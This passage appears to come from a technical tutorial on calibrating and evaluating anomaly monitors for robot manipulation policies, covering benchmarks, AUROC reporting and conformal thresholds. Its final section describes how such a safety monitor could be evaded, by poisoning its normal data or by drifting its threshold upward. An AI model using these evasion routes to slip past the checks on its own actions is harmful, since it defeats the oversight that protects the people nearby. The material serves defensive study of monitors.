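If the builders stage all the abnormal cases on one afternoon, the monitor may appear to detect fallen racks when it is detecting the afternoon light. Mixing the three kinds of case within each recording session reduces this risk. Some abnormal cases should also include a harmless change, such as a fallen rack on the blue mat.

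Annotators need to note when each abnormal condition starts and ends, which is harder than noticing that it occurred. In *RoboVAD*, Dura, Balmuş and Ionescu (2026) recorded a person steering an arm through five tasks, with failures such as collisions and dropped objects. Two of the three researchers independently annotated 50 recordings and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 1.00 for whether a recording contained a failure, but 0.79 for individual frames and 0.71 for the type of failure. A short unscored margin around each start and end time therefore seems sensible.

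### Run the policy to see whether it copes

The labelling rule requires ten rollouts in each permitted scene. For each rollout, the builders should record any damage as well as whether the cup reached the rack. Peng and colleagues scored task completion and safety separately, and found that 6% to 21% of the successful rollouts by their fine-tuned policies broke a safety rule.

They also found that policies can seem safe by doing nothing. Policies without training on the benchmark's tasks broke no safety rule in 78% to 83% of rollouts. In half to four-fifths of those rollouts, the arm never touched a relevant object. If an arm hovers above the table until time runs out, the builders should record the rollout as a failure.

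Simulation can reduce the number of real rollouts needed, but it can't replace them. Peng and colleagues compared simulated and real results in 12 matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real rollouts in each. Task success in simulation correlated strongly with success on the real arm (0.91), but safety violations showed almost no correlation (0.09). Builders could use simulation to find scenes where the policy may struggle, then run those scenes on the real arm to label them.

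A policy can also succeed for a reason that won't hold in other scenes. In *LIBERO-VPro*, π0.5 still succeeded in 93.4% of attempts when the target object was masked in its images, possibly because it had learned where the object usually is. If every test scene has the cup in a familiar place, ten successes don't show that the policy will find a cup somewhere else.

### Split by whole rollout and by type of variation

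Neighbouring frames of a rollout are nearly identical. If builders randomly assign individual frames to the calibration and test sets, near-copies of the calibration frames end up in the test set and make the monitor look better than it is. All frames and camera views of a rollout should therefore go into the same set. All ten rollouts of a scene should also stay together, since they show the same objects in the same places.

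A large number of samples can come from only a few independent runs. The industrial study's plug-insertion data contain 20 ordinary runs of about 43 seconds each, with 500 sensor readings per second. The researchers divide the readings into windows of 100 that advance by one reading at a time, so neighbouring windows share 99 readings. This gives about 21,000 windows per run and 430,000 in total, all from the same 20 runs. The researchers create the windows separately for each run to prevent leakage between runs.

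If the data is split by rollout, the same blue mat can still appear in both the calibration and test sets. The builders should use different mats in the two sets and keep some types of harmless change only for the test. For example, they could calibrate with new mats, cup colours and positions, and test with changes in lighting and background crockery as well. The results for lighting and crockery then give some idea of how the monitor will treat a harmless change that nobody thought of.

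Dura and colleagues hold out tasks and failure types in this way. They divide 1,078 recordings into 367 for training, 82 for validation and 629 for testing. Pouring rice and putting rings on a peg appear only in the test set, as do collisions and failed placements. The detector that did best on familiar tasks and failures was trained on both normal runs and failures. Its AUROC was 0.95 on those familiar cases, but fell to 0.69 on new failure types, 0.72 on new tasks, and 0.67 when both were new.

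One detector trained only on normal recordings improved from 0.74 to 0.80 on new failure types but fell to 0.66 on new tasks. Another fell from 0.64 to 0.52 on new failure types but rose to 0.67 on new tasks. Builders therefore can't assume that a monitor's result on one kind of novelty will carry over to another.

### Legal variations in existing sets

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* introduces BotFails, a dataset that contains both harmless anomalies and failures. In the recordings, a person steers an arm through six household tasks and four industrial ones. The harmless anomalies include somebody walking past in the background or an unknown object lying on the table, while the failures include mistakes by the arm, such as spilling a cup.

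The dataset has separate labels for anomalies and failures. The researchers count a passer-by as positive when testing for anomalies but relabel it negative when testing for failures, while the spilled cup stays positive in both. On a separate soldering dataset, recorded with a learned policy, this relabelling alone lowered their anomaly detector's true-negative rate by 23%. The detector raised the same alarms, but more of them now counted as false.

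BotFails can't show whether a policy copes with the harmless anomalies, because a person controls the arm. It also has few separate anomalies for its size. Dura and colleagues report 129 in about 414,000 frames, or about 13 per task.

LIBERO-Anomaly-10, which Zhou and colleagues built to test RC-NF, has no class for legal variations, only ordinary operation and the three staged faults. In a rollout with a fault, every frame before the fault counts as normal and every frame after it as abnormal, so a score that simply rose with time would separate the two perfectly.

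RoboVAD doesn't have a class for legal variations either. Its normal recordings show the arm handling objects as intended, and its five anomaly types are all failures. The normal recordings of the two held-out tasks are the closest to legal variations, since they are new to the monitor but show nothing wrong. But they show different tasks rather than a familiar task with a harmless change, such as a new tablecloth.

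| Set | Normal cases | Legal variations | Abnormal cases | Does it show whether a policy copes with the legal variations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiGuard | 200 original tasks | 800 checked variants | None staged at the start | Yes |
| BotFails | Ordinary recordings | Harmless anomalies with their own label | Failures | No, a person steers the arm |
| LIBERO-Anomaly-10 | Frames before the fault | None | Three types of fault | Not applicable |
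| RoboVAD | 616 recordings | None | 462 recordings with failures | Not applicable |
| Plug insertion, screwing and polishing | 190 runs | None | 140 runs | Not applicable |

The cup arm's builders can use ManiGuard to learn how a policy handles legal variations, but they also need a set of forbidden scenes on which to test an alarm, which ManiGuard lacks. BotFails has both harmless and harmful events, but it doesn't include the policy they need.

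### The PATCH benchmark

In *PATCH*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested five monitors on two real tasks, putting a cup in a rack and folding a towel. Two arms share a table, with one camera above it and another on each wrist. Before testing the monitors, they ran 30 undisturbed rollouts per task and found that the policies succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The benchmark consists of 400 short windows from real rollouts, divided evenly between the two tasks and four classes. Each window contains camera images, the robot's state and joint effort, and the action chunk that the policy is carrying out. The classes are:

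- **Clean:** nothing outside the robot changes.
- **Irrelevant static change:** clutter stays on the table, but outside the arm's planned path.
- **Transient obstruction:** a towel or hand briefly enters the work area and leaves again.
- **Persistent obstruction:** an object enters the arm's planned path and stays there.

A monitor should raise an alarm only for a persistent obstruction.

To guard against leakage, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues trained all the fitted monitors on the same data, fixed every threshold before scoring the test windows, and used a separate clean set for the three monitors that also needed ordinary rollouts to set their thresholds. They left out windows where it was unclear whether an obstruction had already cleared. They drew the windows at random ten times, used the same windows for every monitor in each draw, and averaged the results. They also recorded which session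 each score came from.

The monitors measure different things. PCA-kmeans scores the whole observation, while RND-A applies random network distillation to inputs that include the planned movement. The FIPER-style monitor follows Römer and colleagues' method and combines the novelty of the observation with the reliability of the action chunk. DINO-Latent Innovation measures changes in patches anywhere in the image. PATCH checks for lasting changes in the arm's planned path that the arm's own movement doesn't explain.

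The table gives the share of windows in each class that raised an alarm. The last column is a new calculation of what the balanced accuracy would have been if the test had included only clean windows and persistent obstructions.

| Monitor | Clean | Irrelevant change | Transient obstruction | Persistent obstruction | Balanced accuracy, all classes | Balanced accuracy, clean and persistent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
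| PCA-kmeans | 1% | 78% | 90% | 99% | 72% | 99% |
| RND-A | 2% | 8% | 20% | 32% | 61% | 65% |
| FIPER-style | 3% | 26% | 39% | 86% | 82% | 91.5% |
| DINO-Latent Innovation | 9% | 12% | 97% | 98% | 80% | 94.5% |
| PATCH | 5% | 4% | 7% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

PCA-kmeans raises an alarm for 78% of irrelevant changes and 90% of transient obstructions. In a test with only clean windows and persistent obstructions, it would still have seemed almost perfect and ranked first, ahead of PATCH. Its false-alarm rate on clean windows is low partly because the researchers set its threshold on clean rollouts. Those rollouts contained no clutter, so calibrating on them couldn't limit how often clutter triggers an alarm.

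RND-A has the opposite problem. It rarely stops the robot for harmless changes, and its true-negative rate of 90% would look good on its own, but it misses about two-thirds of the persistent obstructions.

The class labels give PATCH an advantage in the comparison. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues define an irrelevant change as one outside the arm's projected corridor of motion, and a persistent obstruction as one that stays inside it. Their monitor, PATCH, uses the same corridor to decide which changes matter and also requires them to last. The other monitors have neither rule built in. PATCH still had to recognise the obstructions in real images, so its result is still informative, but some of its lead may come from sharing a definition with the labels. A fairer test would use labels from people who follow written task rules and don't know where the corridor lies.

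PATCH's labels can conflict with the cup arm's rules. An action chunk in this test has 100 movements at 30 per second, or about 3.3 seconds of motion. While the arm is still reaching for the cup, a fallen rack could lie outside that corridor and be labeled irrelevant, although the cup arm's rules require a stop. PATCH also labels a hand passing through as a case for continuing, but the cup arm's rules forbid a hand within reach even for two seconds. Under those rules, some of PCA-kmeans's alarms on transient obstructions would be correct.

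The labels also don't show whether the policies coped with the irrelevant clutter, and the researchers checked success rates only in undisturbed scenes. The clutter seems to be a legal variation, but nobody has shown that it is benign for these policies.

### AUROC, and why results need to be reported by class

Alarm rates depend on the threshold. The *ROC curve* shows how a score performs at every threshold by plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from very high to very low. The *AUROC* is the area under this curve. It equals the chance, mentioned earlier, that a positive outscores a negative, so builders can calculate it by counting pairs of abnormal and negative cases:

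$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\mathbf{1}(a_i > b_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(a_i = b_j)\right]$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the scores of the abnormal cases and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ those of the negatives. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as half.

Suppose the cup arm's monitor scores two abnormal scenes, the fallen rack at 0.36 and a hand at 0.55. It scores two normal scenes at 0.12 and 0.18, and two legal ones, the blue mat at 0.47 and a white cup at 0.31. Both abnormal scenes score higher than both normal ones, so the AUROC against normal cases is 1.0. The hand also scores higher than both legal scenes, but the rack scores higher only than the white cup, so the AUROC against legal cases is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Against all four negatives, it is 7 out of 8, or 0.875.

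The pooled AUROC is always the average of the separate values, weighted by the share of negatives in each class:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w_{\text{normal}}\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{normal}} + w_{\text{legal}}\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{legal}}$$

If 90% of the negatives are normal and 10% are legal, values of 0.99 and 0.40 give

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.93$$

The AUROC against legal cases is only 0.40, so a harmless change gets a higher score than an abnormal case more often than not. The pooled AUROC is still high, at 0.93, and adding more normal rollouts would raise it further without any change to the monitor.

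Pooled false-alarm rates have the same problem. In the PATCH benchmark, PCA-kmeans raised false alarms in 56% of all negative windows, because two-thirds of those windows contained a harmless or passing change. If 90% of the negative windows were clean and 10% contained an irrelevant change, the same monitor's rate would be about 9%.

Averaging over types of fault can also hide a failure. Zhou and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.85 for GPT-5 in their RC-NF tests. It scored 0.91 for the open gripper and 0.89 for the slipping one, but only 0.49 for the arm moving towards the wrong compartment, which is no better than guessing. The average is consistent with counting ten tasks for each gripper fault and three for the wrong compartment, so the low score has little effect on it.

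For video, researchers also have to choose how to combine frames from different recordings. Dura and colleagues calculate a *micro* AUROC, which pools the frames of all recordings, and a *macro* AUROC, which averages the values calculated within each recording. One detector had a micro value of 0.89 and a macro value of 0.94 on familiar tasks and failures. If the blue mat is there throughout a recording, it raises every score in that recording by a similar amount and leaves their order unchanged, so the macro value doesn't reflect a false alarm caused by the mat. A monitor with a single threshold for all recordings would still stop the arm, so the micro value is more informative here.

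### How much a small set can show

A monitor that raises no false alarm in 50 legal cases could still have a false-alarm rate near 6%. If its true rate were $p$ and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be $(1-p)^{50}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 5.8%. By the same 5% criterion, the upper limit on the rate after 20 cases is about 14%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 cases without a false alarm.

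Real cases are often not independent. For example, fifty rollouts might come from five scenes with ten rollouts each. If the monitor fires for one mat, it will probably fire in most of the ten rollouts with that mat. In the worst case, the builders have effectively tested only five cases, and zero alarms would be compatible with the monitor firing in up to 45% of legal scenes. They would learn more about mats from five mats with two rollouts each than from one mat with ten, but they still need ten rollouts per scene to label what the policy can do.

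The same caution applies to PATCH, which has 100 windows per class. Four alarms in 100 independent windows would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 10%. Windows from the same rollout aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The paper's standard deviations measure how much the results vary across different draws of windows, not how much they would vary in a new set of rollouts.

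Zhou, Qiu and colleagues also compared three monitors on the running robots, with 20 disturbances each. The FIPER-style monitor correctly signalled 16 of the blockages, a vision-language model 17, and PATCH 18. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The monitors differed much more in detecting that a blockage had gone. PATCH did so in 18 cases, the FIPER-style monitor in 7 and the vision-language model in 4, a gap too large to attribute to chance even with 20 trials.

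### A reporting table for the cup and the rack

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the cup arm's builders could report a test. "Known" types of legal variation also appear in the calibration set, but with different objects, while "new" types appear only in the test. For abnormal cases, "known" means the builders used the same type while developing the monitor. The AUROC compares each class of negatives with all the abnormal cases.

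| Kind of case | Correct response | Scenes | Rollouts | Alarms | Alarm rate (95% interval) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Continue | 10 | 100 | 2 | 2% (0–7%) | 0.98 |
| Legal, known type, policy copes | Continue | 5 | 50 | 4 | 8% (2–19%) | 0.90 |
| Legal, new type, policy copes | Continue | 5 | 50 | 19 | 38% (25–53%) | 0.55 |
| Legal, policy fails | Ask for help | 3 | 30 | 12 | 40% (23–59%) | – |
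| Abnormal, known type | Stop | 40 | 40 | 37 | 93% (80–98%) | – |
| Abnormal, new type | Stop | 20 | 20 | 15 | 75% (51–91%) | – |

The intervals treat rollouts as independent, so they are too narrow when each scene has ten rollouts. The builders should also list the alarms by scene. If all 19 alarms for new legal types came from two scenes with evening light, the problem is probably lighting, and further tests with crockery won't help much.

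Below the table, they should give the policy's version number, the threshold and the date they fixed it, and the number of scenes they left out as unclear. For abnormal cases, they should also give the typical delay between the start of the condition and the alarm.

The pooled false-alarm rate here is 25 in 200, or 12.5%, but half the negatives in this test set are legal variations. If 90% of the permitted attempts in a particular kitchen are normal and the rest are split equally between known and new types of legal variation, the expected rate is about 4%. Nearly half of those false alarms would come from the new types, although they make up only 5% of the attempts.

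## Setting the alarm threshold

So far, the cup arm's threshold of 0.30 has been an invented number. *Conformal prediction* instead calculates a threshold from held-out rollouts in which the robot should continue, to limit how often the monitor will stop the robot in similar rollouts.

### One peak score per rollout

Suppose the cup arm's builders hold back 50 successful rollouts in normal scenes. The monitor scores every frame, but the builders keep only the highest score from each rollout, its *peak*, because one frame above the threshold is enough to stop the arm. They sort the 50 peaks from lowest to highest and use the one with rank

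$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here $n$ is the number of rollouts, $\alpha$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. For $n = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the formula gives 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the second highest of the 50 peaks.

This works because, if nothing sets a new normal rollout apart from the 50, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when all the peaks are ranked together. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, and the chance of that is 2/51, or 3.9%. More generally, Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021) prove in *The Importance of Being a Band* that, when ties are impossible, the chance of a false alarm is exactly $\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor / (n+1)$, where the brackets mean rounding down.

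With 19 rollouts, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest peak and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. With 18 rollouts, the formula gives a rank of 19, but there are only 18 peaks. A new rollout has a 1 in 19 chance of peaking above all 18, which is more than 5%, so only a monitor that never fires would meet the limit. A 5% limit therefore requires at least 19 rollouts, and a 1% limit at least 99.

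The argument assumes that the calibration rollouts and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. It doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve. Frames within a rollout are not exchangeable, because each resembles the one before it, but Ward and colleagues point out that this doesn't matter if each rollout contributes a single number. (They smooth the scores over 50 samples before taking the peak, which stops one odd frame from deciding the result.)

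Repeated scenes can break the assumption, so a calibration set of 50 scenes with one rollout each is much better than one of five scenes with ten rollouts each.

The 3.9% is also an average over all the calibration sets the builders might have recorded. If their own 50 rollouts have unusually low peaks, the true false-alarm rate will be higher. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the distribution of the true rate. With 50 rollouts, there is about a 28% chance that the true rate is above 5% and a 3% chance that it is above 10%. With 19 rollouts, those chances are 38% and 14%. The paper suggests about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes. Recording that many successful cup-racking attempts would take nearly 17 hours at a minute each.

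This guarantee covers only false alarms. Römer and colleagues note that a similar guarantee for failures would require recordings of failures, which they chose not to rely on. A monitor that gave every rollout a random number would also meet the 5% limit but would catch only about 5% of the fallen racks.

### A surgical robot with 19 calibration rollouts per task

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, set their thresholds with the minimum number of rollouts. Their policies perform four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real surgical robot, including picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. The monitor scores how well each new camera view fits the recent views and the robot's commands. For each task and each of two cameras, the researchers set the threshold at the highest score reached in 19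 successful rollouts.

They then tested the monitor on 320 failed and 80 successful rollouts. With the wrist camera, it caught 95.6% of the failures and raised false alarms in two of the successes (2.5%). Both false alarms came from the task of placing a ring over a post, where they made up 10% of the 20 successes. With so few rollouts, this is compatible with the 5% limit. Over 500 random splits of the successful rollouts into calibration and test sets, the wrist camera's detection rate averaged 94.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points.

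The limit applies to each camera separately. If either camera can stop the robot, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 10%, because the two may fire in different rollouts. A monitor with a separate threshold for every image patch has many more chances to raise a false alarm. Requiring both cameras to fire keeps the limit at 5%, but it lowered the detection rate to 45.6%, because the fixed camera missed more than half of the failures.

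### A threshold that changes during the rollout

A constant threshold has to be high enough for the most variable part of the task. Suppose the cup arm's normal scores stay near 0.10 while it reaches for the cup and rise to about 0.25 when it releases the cup over the rack. A score of 0.22 is ordinary during release but suspicious during reaching, and a constant threshold of 0.30 would not raise an alarm in either phase.

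The second stage of FAIL-Detect, the design by Xu and colleagues, uses a *time-varying band*, which is a separate threshold for each moment of the rollout:

1. Divide the successful calibration rollouts into two groups, A and B.
2. At each time step $t$, calculate the average score in group A, $\mu_t$.
3. Choose a width profile $s_t$. It can be constant, or it can be wider wherever the scores in group A vary more, leaving out the most extreme rollouts.
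4. For each rollout in group B, find its largest scaled deviation, $D_j = \max_t\,(\text{score}_t - \mu_t)/s_t$.
5. Sort these deviations and choose $h$ by the same ranking rule as before.
6. Raise an alarm when the score at time $t$ exceeds $\mu_t + h\,s_t$.

(The paper's appendix prints the subtraction in step 4 the other way round. That version would measure how far scores fall below the average, so builders should check this line before copying it.)

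Although the band has a threshold for every moment, each rollout in group B contributes only one number. With the band, as with a constant threshold, the probability that a new successful rollout ever raises an alarm is therefore at most $\alpha$. Römer and colleagues prove this for both.

A threshold set separately at each time step doesn't have this guarantee, because every step is another chance for a false alarm. Römer and colleagues tested such a threshold on a monitor that combines two scores. With it, the monitor caught 91% of failures but interrupted 35% of successes, compared with 72% and 16% for the band and 59% and 13% for the constant threshold.

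Bands need more data, because the rollouts that set the centre can't also set the width. *Foresight* (2026) describes calculating both from the same successful rollouts. Each rollout then pulls the average towards itself, so it lies closer to the centre than a new rollout will. With ten rollouts, a new one will typically deviate about 11% more than the ten did, and the band will be too narrow. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) avoids this by using half of the demonstrations to fit the detector and dividing the other half between setting the band's centre and setting its width.

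Real-robot experiments rarely produce enough successes for all these splits. Xu and colleagues aimed for a 5% limit throughout, but five of their eight real-robot settings had fewer than 19 successes to set the width, and one had only 12. Setting the width from the largest deviation among 12 rollouts guarantees a limit of 1 in 13, or 7.7%, at best. They also report that changing $\alpha$ had little effect on the real robot, because with so few rollouts many values of $\alpha$ give the same threshold. Römer and colleagues had ten calibration rollouts for each real task and averaged their results over limits from 1% to 10%. Even if they used all ten to set a constant threshold, they could guarantee only the 10% limit.

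Designers can save data by taking the band's centre and shape from demonstrations and using all the successful policy rollouts to set its width. Huang and colleagues did this when they compared bands with constant thresholds on the same scores. With the wrist camera, the band removed both of the constant threshold's false alarms but caught 87.5% of the failures instead of 95.6%. With the fixed camera, the band caught 50.6% instead of 46.2%, but its false-alarm rate was 5% instead of 0%. A band is therefore not always better, and a constant threshold is easier to calibrate and explain.

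Demonstrations are less suitable for setting the width, because a person and a policy move differently. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the typical peak in successful policy rollouts was 2% to 8% lower than in held-out demonstrations, and the peaks usually varied less. A threshold set from demonstrations would probably have been too high, so the monitor would have missed more failures.

### Calibrating on normal cases alone

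All these guarantees apply only to new rollouts that resemble the calibration rollouts. If the builders calibrate only in normal scenes, the 5% limit doesn't cover scenes with the blue mat. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* has the same gap. It states that its guarantee assumes exchangeability and that the unseen tasks in its tests were unavailable for calibration.

Xu and colleagues tested such a threshold in changed scenes. In simulation, bands calibrated in ordinary conditions still worked well after the camera moved. On the real robot, with a crumpled towel or a cleaning cloth of a new colour, bands calibrated this way sometimes stopped nearly every successful rollout. Calibrating on successes from each changed setting generally worked better, but required collecting those successes first.

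Many of the rollouts that the alarm interrupted may have been slow or jerky and should perhaps count as failures, but that depends on the labelling rules. If the rules set a time limit and a rollout exceeds it, the alarm is correct. Otherwise it is a false alarm, even if the movement was clumsy.

Suppose the cup arm completes 1,000 attempts in a kitchen, and the policy copes with every legal variation.

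| Kind of case | Rollouts | Alarm rate | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 780 | 5% | 39 |
| Legal variation | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Abnormal | 20 | 95% | 19 |

The monitor meets its 5% false-alarm limit for normal cases and catches 19 of the 20 abnormal ones. But it also raises 159 false alarms, 120 of them for legal variations, so about one alarm in nine is real. The false-alarm rate across all permitted rollouts is 16%.

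### Adding legal variations to the calibration set

The simplest remedy is to calibrate on normal and legal cases in the proportions in which they occur. The limit then applies to all 980 permitted rollouts together, allowing 49 false alarms on average. However, the higher threshold also misses more abnormal cases.

To estimate this effect, assume that the peak scores for each kind of case follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the averages are 0 for normal cases, 1.90 for legal ones and 3.29 for abnormal ones, a threshold of 1.64 reproduces the alarm rates above. The next table shows the expected number of alarms at other thresholds, assuming very large calibration sets.

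| How the builders set the threshold | Threshold | Alarms in 780 normal | Alarms in 200 legal | Alarms in 20 abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cases, 5% limit | 1.64 | 39 | 120 | 19 |
| Normal cases, 2.5% limit | 1.96 | 20 | 95 | 18 |
| Normal and legal cases together, 5% limit | 2.64 | 3 | 46 | 15 |
| Legal cases alone, 5% limit | 3.54 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

A stricter limit on normal cases removes only some of the false alarms, because most of them come from legal variations. Calibrating on both kinds together cuts the false alarms from 159 to 49 but loses four correct alarms. It also divides the false alarms very unevenly, since the monitor now stops 0.4% of normal rollouts and 23% of legal ones, or 5% overall. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives a more extreme example, in which a method is right 90% of the time overall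 because it is right for everyone in a group that makes up 90% of the population and wrong for everyone else.

The setting in the bottom row keeps both groups within 5%, but the monitor then misses 12 of the 20 abnormal cases, which is too many if they include people's hands.

### Calibrating each group separately

The builders could instead keep the lower threshold for normal scenes and use the higher one only when there is a legal variation. With the same bell curves, this would give 39 false alarms in normal cases and 10 in legal ones. Abnormal cases in familiar surroundings would still set off an alarm 95% of the time, because the lower threshold would still apply.

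Choosing the right group's threshold at run time is difficult. "Legal variation" can't be one of the groups, because assigning a scene to it would require already having established that the scene is not abnormal, which is the monitor's task. The groups have to be based on information that a source other than the monitor can supply, whether or not the scene is abnormal. For example, a light sensor could distinguish day from evening, and a person could press a button after laying a mat.

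The monitor then also applies the higher threshold to abnormal scenes in an unfamiliar group. If a fallen rack on a mat scores about the same as a fallen rack on bare wood, the monitor will catch it only 40% of the time. The rack on the mat may score higher, since both the mat and the rack are unfamiliar, but the builders should test such combinations.

Each group also needs its own calibration rollouts. Four kinds of lighting and three table coverings make 12 groups, and a 5% limit in each would require at least 228 successful rollouts. Merging groups with similar scores would reduce that number, but the builders would have to choose the groups before collecting the final calibration scores.

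### Reweighting the calibration rollouts

Sometimes the calibration set includes every group but in the wrong proportions. Suppose it contains 90 normal rollouts and 10 legal ones, while 20% of the permitted attempts in the kitchen are legal variations. The builders can weight each rollout by its group's share in the kitchen divided by that group's share in the calibration set. A legal rollout then has a weight of 0.20/0.10 = 2, and a normal one 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89.

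The threshold is the score at which the weights, added from the lowest score to the highest, first reach 95% of their total. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is treated as infinite. With equal weights, this gives the same threshold as the ordinary ranking rule.

Large weights make the result less reliable. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which is the number of equally weighted rollouts that would be about as informative. In this example it is 90, so the weights reduce reliability only slightly. If only 2 of the 100 calibration rollouts were legal, each would need a weight of 10, and the effective size would fall to about 38. A new legal case would then account for 9% of the total weight, which is more than 5%, so there would be no finite threshold for it.

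Reweighting also assumes that only the proportions have changed. It doesn't help if the kitchen's mats score higher than the mats in the calibration set, or if the calibration set contains no mats.

### When the score puts cases in the wrong order

In the bell-curve example, a random abnormal case scores higher than a random legal one about 84% of the time, so a higher threshold still catches some abnormal cases. If both kinds had the same average score, any threshold that passed 95% of the legal cases would also pass 95% of the abnormal ones.

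The cup arm's first monitor scores the harmless blue mat higher than the fallen rack, at 0.47 against 0.36. Adding mats to the calibration set might raise the threshold to 0.50, which would stop the false alarm but also let the arm carry on towards the fallen rack. Conformal prediction, groups and weights affect only where the threshold is set, not the scores themselves. Ranking the rack above the mat requires a different score or a second source of evidence.

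Adding legal variations to the fitting data does change the scores. If the builders add recordings with several green and striped mats to the monitor's stored frames, the stored frame nearest to the blue mat will show another mat, and the distance might fall from 0.47 to 0.20. If the rack stays at 0.36, a threshold of 0.30 will then flag the rack but not the blue mat. In the two-feature example, adding recordings in different lighting likewise lowered the open curtains' score from above the overhanging cup's to below it.

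New fitting data can also make abnormal inputs harder to detect. Once the stored frames include many patterned cloths, a frame showing a knife on a patterned cloth may be closer to one of them than it was to the frames of bare wood. The builders should test the abnormal cases again after refitting. They also need to recalculate every calibration score, because the old threshold was set from the old scores.

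The same recording should not be used both to build the score and to set the threshold. With a nearest-neighbour score, every frame of a stored rollout has a distance of zero to itself. A threshold set from those rollouts would also be zero, so the monitor would stop almost every new attempt. The problem is milder with learned scores, where a network usually fits its training data better than new data. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee strictly requires separate data, but they used the same rollouts for both and report that this worked well.

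### Adjusting the threshold during use

Even a well-calibrated threshold can go out of date. Ward and colleagues write that a guarantee may not hold after deployment because surroundings change, operators differ, hardware wears and sensors drift. They conclude that long-term use needs adaptive calibration or refitting.

The builders can handle slow changes by giving recent rollouts more weight. They might use only the latest 100, or reduce each rollout's weight by 1% every time a new one arrives. With the 1% reduction, the effective sample size never exceeds about 199.

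*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives a formula for how much old data can weaken the guarantee. It uses the *total variation distance* between old and new conditions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the cup arm has 100 equally weighted calibration rollouts, 50 from before someone replaced the kitchen lamp and 50 from after. If the distance between the two periods is 0.2, the formula adds 2 × (50/101) × 0.2, or about 20 percentage points, to the 5% limit. Dropping the 50 old rollouts restores the 5% limit and leaves enough rollouts for a finite threshold.

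A monitor could also adjust its threshold as each result arrives. For example, it could raise the threshold by 0.019 after every false alarm and lower it by 0.001 after every permitted rollout without an alarm. The two adjustments balance when 5% of the permitted rollouts raise an alarm. Xu and colleagues suggest a related idea for future work, changing $\alpha$ while the robot is running.

This rule needs someone to decide which alarms were false, and it can make the monitor too tolerant. If the blue mat stays on the table for a week, the threshold will keep rising until the mat sets off few alarms. Four false alarms in a row raise the threshold from 0.30 to 0.376, which is already too high to catch the fallen rack. A fixed upper limit on the threshold would prevent this, though the false-alarm rate might then stay above 5%.

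### Which reviewed alarms may join the normal data

Before adding the recording of a false alarm to the monitor's normal data, reviewers should apply the labelling rule to the whole scene without seeing its score.

| What the review finds | What to do with the recording |
|---|---|
| The scene is permitted throughout and the policy copes | Use it for fitting or calibration, never both |
| The scene is permitted but the policy fails | Use it to improve the policy, and keep it out of the monitor's normal data |
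| The scene is not permitted, whatever the policy did | Add it to the abnormal cases |
| The evidence is unclear | Leave it out until further rollouts settle it |

An alarm usually interrupts the attempt, so the recording doesn't show whether the arm would have succeeded or how high the score would have risen. Before using the scene for calibration, someone has to stage it again and let the arm finish under supervision.

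Adding only the false alarms would also distort the threshold. Suppose the builders restage all 159 false alarms from the kitchen example and add them to their 50 calibration rollouts. Most of the 209 peaks would then be above the old threshold, and the new threshold would be the 200th-lowest peak. In the bell-curve example, this would leave about nine false alarms in the 980 permitted rollouts, but the monitor would catch only about eight of the 20 abnormal cases. Adding a random sample of permitted rollouts, whether or not they raised alarms, avoids this bias.

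### How abnormal cases could become accepted

An automatic system might add every successful rollout to the normal data, because success is easy to record. If a kitchen knife often lies beside the rack and the arm never hits it, the monitor would gradually come to classify knives as normal. Abnormal scenes that never set off an alarm could also end up in the normal data, since nobody would have a reason to review them.

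Very few abnormal rollouts are enough to raise the threshold. If the builders have 19 clean calibration rollouts and add one abnormal rollout with a higher peak, the ranking rule sets the threshold at the 20th of 20 peaks, which is the abnormal one. With 50 clean rollouts, it takes two abnormal ones. The threshold can be raised this way once high-scoring abnormal rollouts make up a share of the calibration set close to $\alpha$.

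Slow changes can also escape notice. If the rack slips by 1 mm a week, a monitor that keeps only recent recordings will always find it close to where it was. After 21 weeks, the rack is more than 2 cm from its marks, and the written rules require a stop. Comparing the rack's position with the marks would detect the slip, as would keeping a reference set that nobody updates.

An attacker could exploit the same weaknesses. Someone with access to the stored recordings could label a few knife scenes as normal. Someone with access only to the kitchen could set off several false alarms with harmless objects, wait for the threshold to rise, and then place a dangerous object in the arm's path. They could also move a forbidden object a little closer to the rack each day, so each scene resembles one that a reviewer has already accepted.

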